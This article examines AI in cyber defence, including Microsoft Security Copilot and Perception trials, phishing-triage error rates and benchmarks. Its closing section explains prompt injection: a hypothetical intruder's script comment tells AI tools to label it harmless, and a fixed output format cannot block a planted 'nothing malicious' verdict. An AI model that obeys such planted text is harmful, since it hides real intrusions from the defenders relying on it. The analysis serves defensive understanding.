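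However, defenders have to work to gain that knowledge, while an intruder needs to find only one path and has good tools for doing so. BloodHound, a free program first released in 2016, draws an attack graph of a Windows network from information that an ordinary employee's account can often read. A defender who relies on an outdated inventory may know less about the relevant part of the network than an intruder can learn in an afternoon.

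A better argument for the defenders' advantage is that they can change the network. Lambert recommends retiring old systems, reviewing who has access to what, keeping an accurate inventory, and deleting unused accounts, forgotten servers and abandoned cloud resources. Retiring a server deletes a point from the graph, and withdrawing an access right deletes a link. Phishing-resistant sign-in methods leave the link in place, but an attacker can't cross it with a stolen password.

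His remaining reason is that defenders now cooperate more. He says companies use trusted groups to tell competitors about breaches, which was taboo ten years ago. He offers no figures, but he has worked in the field throughout that decade and is well placed to notice. Criminals cooperate too, by renting each other malware, phishing kits and access to corporate networks. Hutchins says these services are usually cheaper and more effective than anything an attacker could build with AI.

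### AI on the attacking side

In his article, Hutchins argues against the sales pitch that attackers now move at "machine speed" and only AI can stop them. He points out that self-spreading attacks are old. In 2003 the SQL Slammer worm doubled its infections every 8.5 seconds. He also cites the security company CrowdStrike's figures for breakout time, the time an intruder takes to get from a first foothold to another machine or to higher privileges. The average fell to 29 minutes in 2025, but it had been falling since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

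Hutchins's best argument is that if a company needs 30 minutes to shut an intruder out, the average intruder escapes even when AI triages the alert instantly. For alerts that are rarely false, he would have the software quarantine the machine and lock the account automatically, which needs no generative AI. Microsoft's automatic isolation follows the same logic. Better still, he would keep the credentials where an intruder on the machine can't read them. This works however fast the intruder is, because it removes the link from the laptop to the help-desk account in the six-point network.

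Hutchins's other evidence is now out of date. He said AI-automated attacks were "still extremely rare", and he cited a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took over an undefended simulated network in only three of ten attempts. On 1 December 2026 KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that two AI models had solved the institute's hardest hacking test, which has no planted flaw. By then the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organizations on computer security, had also seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers were combining cheap AI models with software that security testers had built to probe networks. These tools search exhaustively, learn from failures immediately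 and cost little to run.

David Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks AI will favor attackers in the short term, and Martin (2026) summarizes his reasoning in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacking program gets a clear signal of success, because the break-in either works or doesn't. A defending program often can't tell whether it has succeeded, and it acts on live systems, where a wrong firewall rule can stop the business just as an attack can. In the six-point network, an intruder's AI can try the help-desk account on the server and see at once whether it gets in. If a defender's AI withdraws the account's rights, it may not find out that the help desk needed them until the next breakdown.

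### What good upkeep would have stopped

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC said in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. None of the weaknesses that attackers were exploiting was new. The agency warned that an attacker can now take just minutes to find a forgotten key or an unprotected interface between programs that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

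This agrees closely with Lambert's advice on upkeep. The forgotten key is the same kind of problem as his unused accounts and abandoned cloud resources, and the remedy is also to find it first and remove it. Chismon gives much less support to Lambert's hopes for AI, saying that defensive agents aren't ready for organizations to rely on and suggesting they start with low-risk work such as summarizing threat intelligence for analysts. The NCSC is building an AI defense system for government networks and critical infrastructure, so its objection is to depending on the technology too early.

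The finding covers only attacks that the NCSC knows about. Martin reports that the current tools are noisy and therefore easy to detect, but the agency warns that later ones may be stealthier. Organizations also prevent far less than they could. In December, the NCSC advised them to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours. In JupiterOne's 2022 data, half of the unresolved findings had been open for more than a year.

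## How Security Copilot works and what trials of it found

Most of the AI in security products is what Lambert calls "task-based" in his 2023 essay on threat intelligence. It does one job well, such as spotting phishing emails, and customers benefit from it but can't interact with it. He expected generative AI, which people can question in ordinary language, to "upskill defenders everywhere". Security Copilot, which Microsoft announced in March 2023, fits this second description, but the essay doesn't mention it, and Lambert doesn't appear to have commented on it by name since. Trials of Security Copilot therefore test his general prediction rather than a claim he made about the product.

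### One question, step by step

Suppose the analyst at the fictional manufacturer asks Security Copilot which machines have contacted the implant's server in the past 180 days, and who is known to use that server. A language model can't answer from its training data, which doesn't include the manufacturer's logs, and retraining it every day would cost too much. Brandon Dixon, a product manager for Security Copilot, explained the usual solution, retrieval-augmented generation, in the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Microsoft Secure in San Francisco* (2024). Software fetches current information from another source and gives it to the model with the question, and the model writes its answer from that material.

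To answer the first half of this question, the model writes a Kusto query much like the one an experienced hunter would type, which returns a list of laptops. For the second half, the software looks up the server's address in Microsoft's threat intelligence. Sherrod DeGrippo, Microsoft's director of threat intelligence strategy, says in IT Brew's *How Microsoft’s Threat Intelligence team uses AI to catch threats* that her colleagues curate this intelligence by hand.

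The results must fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, and logs easily exceed that limit. The detection agent in *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* retrieves a median of 3,456 log rows per incident and an average of 68,447. The agent condenses repetitive rows into summaries before the model analyzes them.

The analyst then checks the answer. She needs to read the query as well as the prose, because the model can choose the wrong table, just as a newcomer can. This complicates the idea of upskilling, because a newcomer who can't write the query has the most to gain from the tool but is also the least likely to notice its mistake.

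Security Copilot became generally available on 1 April 2024, according to Futurum's *Microsoft Copilot for Security Increases the Efficacy of Security*. It launched with five functions: summarizing incidents, explaining scripts, drafting incident reports, writing Kusto queries and guiding incident response. Its plug-ins then only read data. Dixon said his team wanted plug-ins that could also act, for example by isolating a user, but first had to work out which actions should require consent.

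### Guided response

*AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes guided response as a system built on random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. The system uses no language model. Every week the software retrains the forests on the verdicts that customers' analysts gave to past incidents: real attack, false alarm, or genuine but harmless activity. In Lambert's terms this is task-based AI, although Microsoft sold it as part of a generative product.

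Across 12 regions, the triage model's precision averaged 87% and its recall 86%. In live use, customers see a recommendation only if the model is confident enough to be right 90% of the time, which is the case for 41% of incidents. (Freitas and Gharib list the 41% as recall in their introduction, but it is the share of incidents that receive a recommendation.)

The most serious mistake the model can make is to dismiss a real attack. In one region, analysts had graded 1,149 of the test incidents as real attacks, and the model classified 220 of them, or 19%, as harmless or as false alarms. Freitas and Gharib describe this mistake as rare and put it at 2.4%, because they divide by all 9,160 incidents in the test, most of which weren't attacks. The model also learns from analysts' grades, so it can repeat their habitual errors.

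### From assistant to agents

A chat assistant helps only with incidents that somebody opens. By Microsoft's internal measurements, an organization can have up to 232 incidents a day, and analysts never resolve 51% of them. Microsoft therefore added agents that start work without an analyst's prompt. The Phishing Triage Agent assesses suspicious emails that employees report and closes the ones it judges harmless. In November, Microsoft (2026) said that a broader Triage Agent can handle about 80% of the alerts in a typical Defender queue, a figure that measures coverage, not accuracy.

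Microsoft now sells its security agents under another name, Perception. In July, Microsoft's *Rethinking security for the age of AI* (2026) introduced Project Perception, in which "red" agents look for ways to break in, "blue" agents investigate and "green" agents repair weaknesses. It entered public preview on 3 August and became generally available in November as Microsoft Perception. *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that four of the blue agents and a Recon Agent were ready for general use by then. The product menu on the page for *What's new in Microsoft Security* (Myers, 2026), dated 3 December, lists Perception but not Security Copilot.

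Security Copilot still exists, however. In September Microsoft described Perception as the system that "includes all security agents" and Security Copilot as its chat interface. On its Perception page, Microsoft now calls Perception "AI that acts" and Security Copilot "AI that assists", and says they are complementary and priced separately. The results Microsoft published for Security Copilot's agents are therefore probably more relevant to Perception today than to the assistant. In March 2026 Microsoft was including Security Copilot in two of its large business licenses, E5 and E7, at no additional cost.

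### Who gained most

Microsoft ran nearly all the studies of these tools, and there seems to be no independent trial of Security Copilot. But in several of Microsoft's trials, its economists randomly chose who would use the AI, so those trials can show that the AI caused the difference in results.

The best-known figures come from a November 2023 trial with 149 security novices who had basic IT skills. Those using Security Copilot were 44% more accurate and 26% faster. Microsoft's *Navigating cyberthreats and strengthening defenses in the era of AI*, which describes the sample in a footnote, presents these figures as evidence that Security Copilot helps analysts "regardless of their expertise level". In March 2024 Microsoft reported much smaller accuracy gains for experienced analysts.

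Later trials extended beyond security analysts. One was *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024). A comparison in *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) includes its results. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, 2025) tested an agent that helps administrators manage the rules for who can sign in and under what conditions.

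| Participants | Gain in accuracy | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|
| 149 security novices, 2023 | 44% | 26% |
| Experienced security analysts, 2024 | 7% | 22% |
| IT administrators, 2024 | 35% | 31% |
| 162 identity administrators, 2025 | 48% | 43% |

The difference between novices' and experienced analysts' results is the best support for Lambert's word "upskill", although Microsoft didn't design the two trials for comparison. Specialists can benefit too, since the identity administrators gained the most in the table, and their largest gains came on demanding tasks such as finding gaps in a company's basic protections. All these figures describe people who had access to the AI, so they don't show whether anyone gained skills that would last without it.

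Bono, Grana and Xu studied real security operations centers by matching 89 organizations that adopted Security Copilot with 88 similar ones that didn't. They compared how the time to resolve an incident changed in each group, using 95,522 incidents from 2024. Relative to the others, adopters were 3% slower in the first month, 13% faster in the second and 30% faster from the third. Only the 30% difference was statistically significant, and barely so (p = 0.049).

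This study can't show cause and effect, as its authors acknowledge. A company that buys Security Copilot may have raised its security budget and hired more analysts at the same time. The main analysis also left out incidents that took more than 12 hours to resolve. It didn't measure whether the analysts were right, so it could count a wrongly dismissed attack as a quickly resolved incident.

### When the agent is wrong

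The most informative trial since then tested the Phishing Triage Agent. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) gave 167 security analysts 25 emails each that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked without AI. Another saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it classified as malicious at the front of the queue. The remaining analysts got the emails in the same order but didn't know that an AI had chosen it.

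With the agent, analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. This figure assumes that they read only the emails the agent flags as malicious, as they do in the actual product, and that the agent makes no mistakes. It had made none on the 93 emails Bono drew from, but only 11 of those were malicious. If 20% of emails are malicious and the agent's precision and recall are both 80%, the gain falls to 3.1 times. In both cases, about 83% of the gain came from skipping the emails the agent didn't flag, and 17% from seeing its verdicts and explanations. Most of the benefit was therefore saved labor rather than upskilling.

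The agent's verdicts had all been correct, so Bono replaced some with wrong ones and wrote plausible reasons for them. The table shows how often analysts then misjudged an email.

| Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw the verdict | Analysts without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless, correct | 14% | 35% |
| Malicious, wrong | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, wrong | 46% | 17% |

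Only the differences for "harmless" verdicts were statistically significant. Analysts seem to have examined "malicious" verdicts about as critically as they would have examined the emails alone, but they relied heavily on the agent when its verdict was "harmless."

Bono's own figures cast some doubt on his conclusion that analysts need not reread emails the agent has cleared, and that the product should close them, as it does. If the agent catches 80% of malicious emails and analysts confirm 88% of those, the combined catch rate is 70% (0.80 × 0.88). Analysts without AI caught 79%, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. If analysts also read the cleared emails, they would catch 54% of the malicious emails the agent missed, even while trusting it too much, and the total would rise to 81%.

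That would take a lot of time, because in Bono's setup only one cleared email in 20 was malicious. A quicker precaution would be to have analysts grade a random sample of cleared emails without seeing the verdict. They wouldn't catch every mistake, but the company would learn how often the agent makes them.

### Investigations without an analyst

The detection agent, whose alerts customers graded, has a broader task, similar to Lambert's "hunting until closure". It starts from an incident and collects related log entries in two rounds. Then it lists possible explanations, including harmless ones, and looks for evidence for and against each. At this stage it ignores the existing alerts so they don't bias it toward finding an attack. In about 15% of incidents it finds malicious activity that the original alerts missed and raises a new alert.

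A typical investigation takes 28 minutes and costs about two dollars in model use. The average intruder moves beyond the first foothold in about the same time, so the agent is better suited to uncovering the rest of an intrusion than to stopping its first steps.

Customers can grade only the alerts they receive, so their grades don't show what the agent misses. To measure that, Microsoft's researchers took ten complex incidents, removed all the alerts from one phase of each attack, and had the agent search the raw logs for the missing activity. Using OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the agent recovered 66% of it with a precision of 97%. A simpler version that judged each log entry separately recovered 44% with a precision of 64%, which suggests that following leads helps a model as it helps a human hunter. But ten incidents is a very small sample, and the agent had other alerts to start from in each.

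Wu, Velazco and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built a larger public test of the same skill, *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025). They staged eight attacks on a fictional company, Alpine Ski House, collected its logs in 57 tables, and drew a graph linking each alert to the accounts, files and addresses involved. For each question, the model gets details from one alert and has to find a detail from another by querying the tables. A correct answer earns 1 point. A wrong answer that contains the last step before the solution earns 0.4, and earlier steps earn less.

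On the 589 test questions, GPT-4o averaged 0.293, o3 0.456, GPT-5.1 0.582 and Claude Opus 4.5 0.606. The top two models date from late 2025, and AI companies have since released much stronger ones, so a current model would probably score well above 0.606. No newer official result seems to have appeared. *DiagChain* (2026), a benchmark paper by other researchers, says these results leave substantial room for improvement and notes that scores vary with the length of the path to the answer.

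Microsoft (2025) also uses the benchmark to evaluate AI features in Security Copilot, but the published scores are for the models alone. Because every answer comes from an alert, the benchmark can't measure threat hunting for intruders who haven't triggered one.

Results can also change sharply with the difficulty of the cases. In August 2025 Microsoft described Project Ire, a prototype agent that takes programs apart to decide whether they are malicious. On a set of Windows drivers, its precision was 98% and its recall 83%. On nearly 4,000 files that other automated systems had failed to classify, its precision was still 89%, but its recall was only 26%. A company could act on most of the prototype's warnings about such files, but couldn't assume that unflagged files were safe.

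### Fabricated evidence and hidden instructions

A language model can write a fluent answer that its data doesn't support, so the detection agent's software checks each proposed alert against the logs and discards it if the evidence is missing. This should stop many invented findings, but it can't stop the model from misreading real evidence. Microsoft's researchers reviewed the agent's false alarms and found that many were based on real but ambiguous log entries.

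An attacker can also plant instructions in the material a model reads, known as prompt injection. The fictional intruder could add a comment to his script in which he claims that the IT department has approved it and tells AI tools to classify it as harmless. A human analyst would probably find the comment suspicious, but a language model might follow it because it receives both the analyst's instructions and the intruder's comment as text.

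Microsoft's researchers acknowledge that attackers may control some of what the detection agent reads. They filter its inputs for hidden instructions and accept its outputs only in a fixed format. The format makes it harder for an intruder to divert the model to an unrelated task, but the format alone won't stop an instruction to report "nothing malicious", which is a valid output. The researchers give no figures on how often the safeguards work, and they list attackers who shape log data to confuse the model as a problem for future research. DeGrippo told IT Brew that Microsoft also has a team that tries to break the model behind Security Copilot.

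Another defense is to limit what a deceived agent can do. Microsoft gives Perception's agents only the permissions they need, logs their actions and requires human approval for critical ones. Montenegro (2026), in *Microsoft’s Project Perception Bets on Agents That Act, Not Just Alert*, regards the human in the loop as a constraint because he thinks the product's value lies in autonomous action. Approval is a good safeguard if an intruder tricks an agent into shutting down a server, provided the person approving the action actually checks it. It gives much less protection if the intruder tricks an agent into classifying a malicious email as harmless, because the agent then closes the case without asking for approval.
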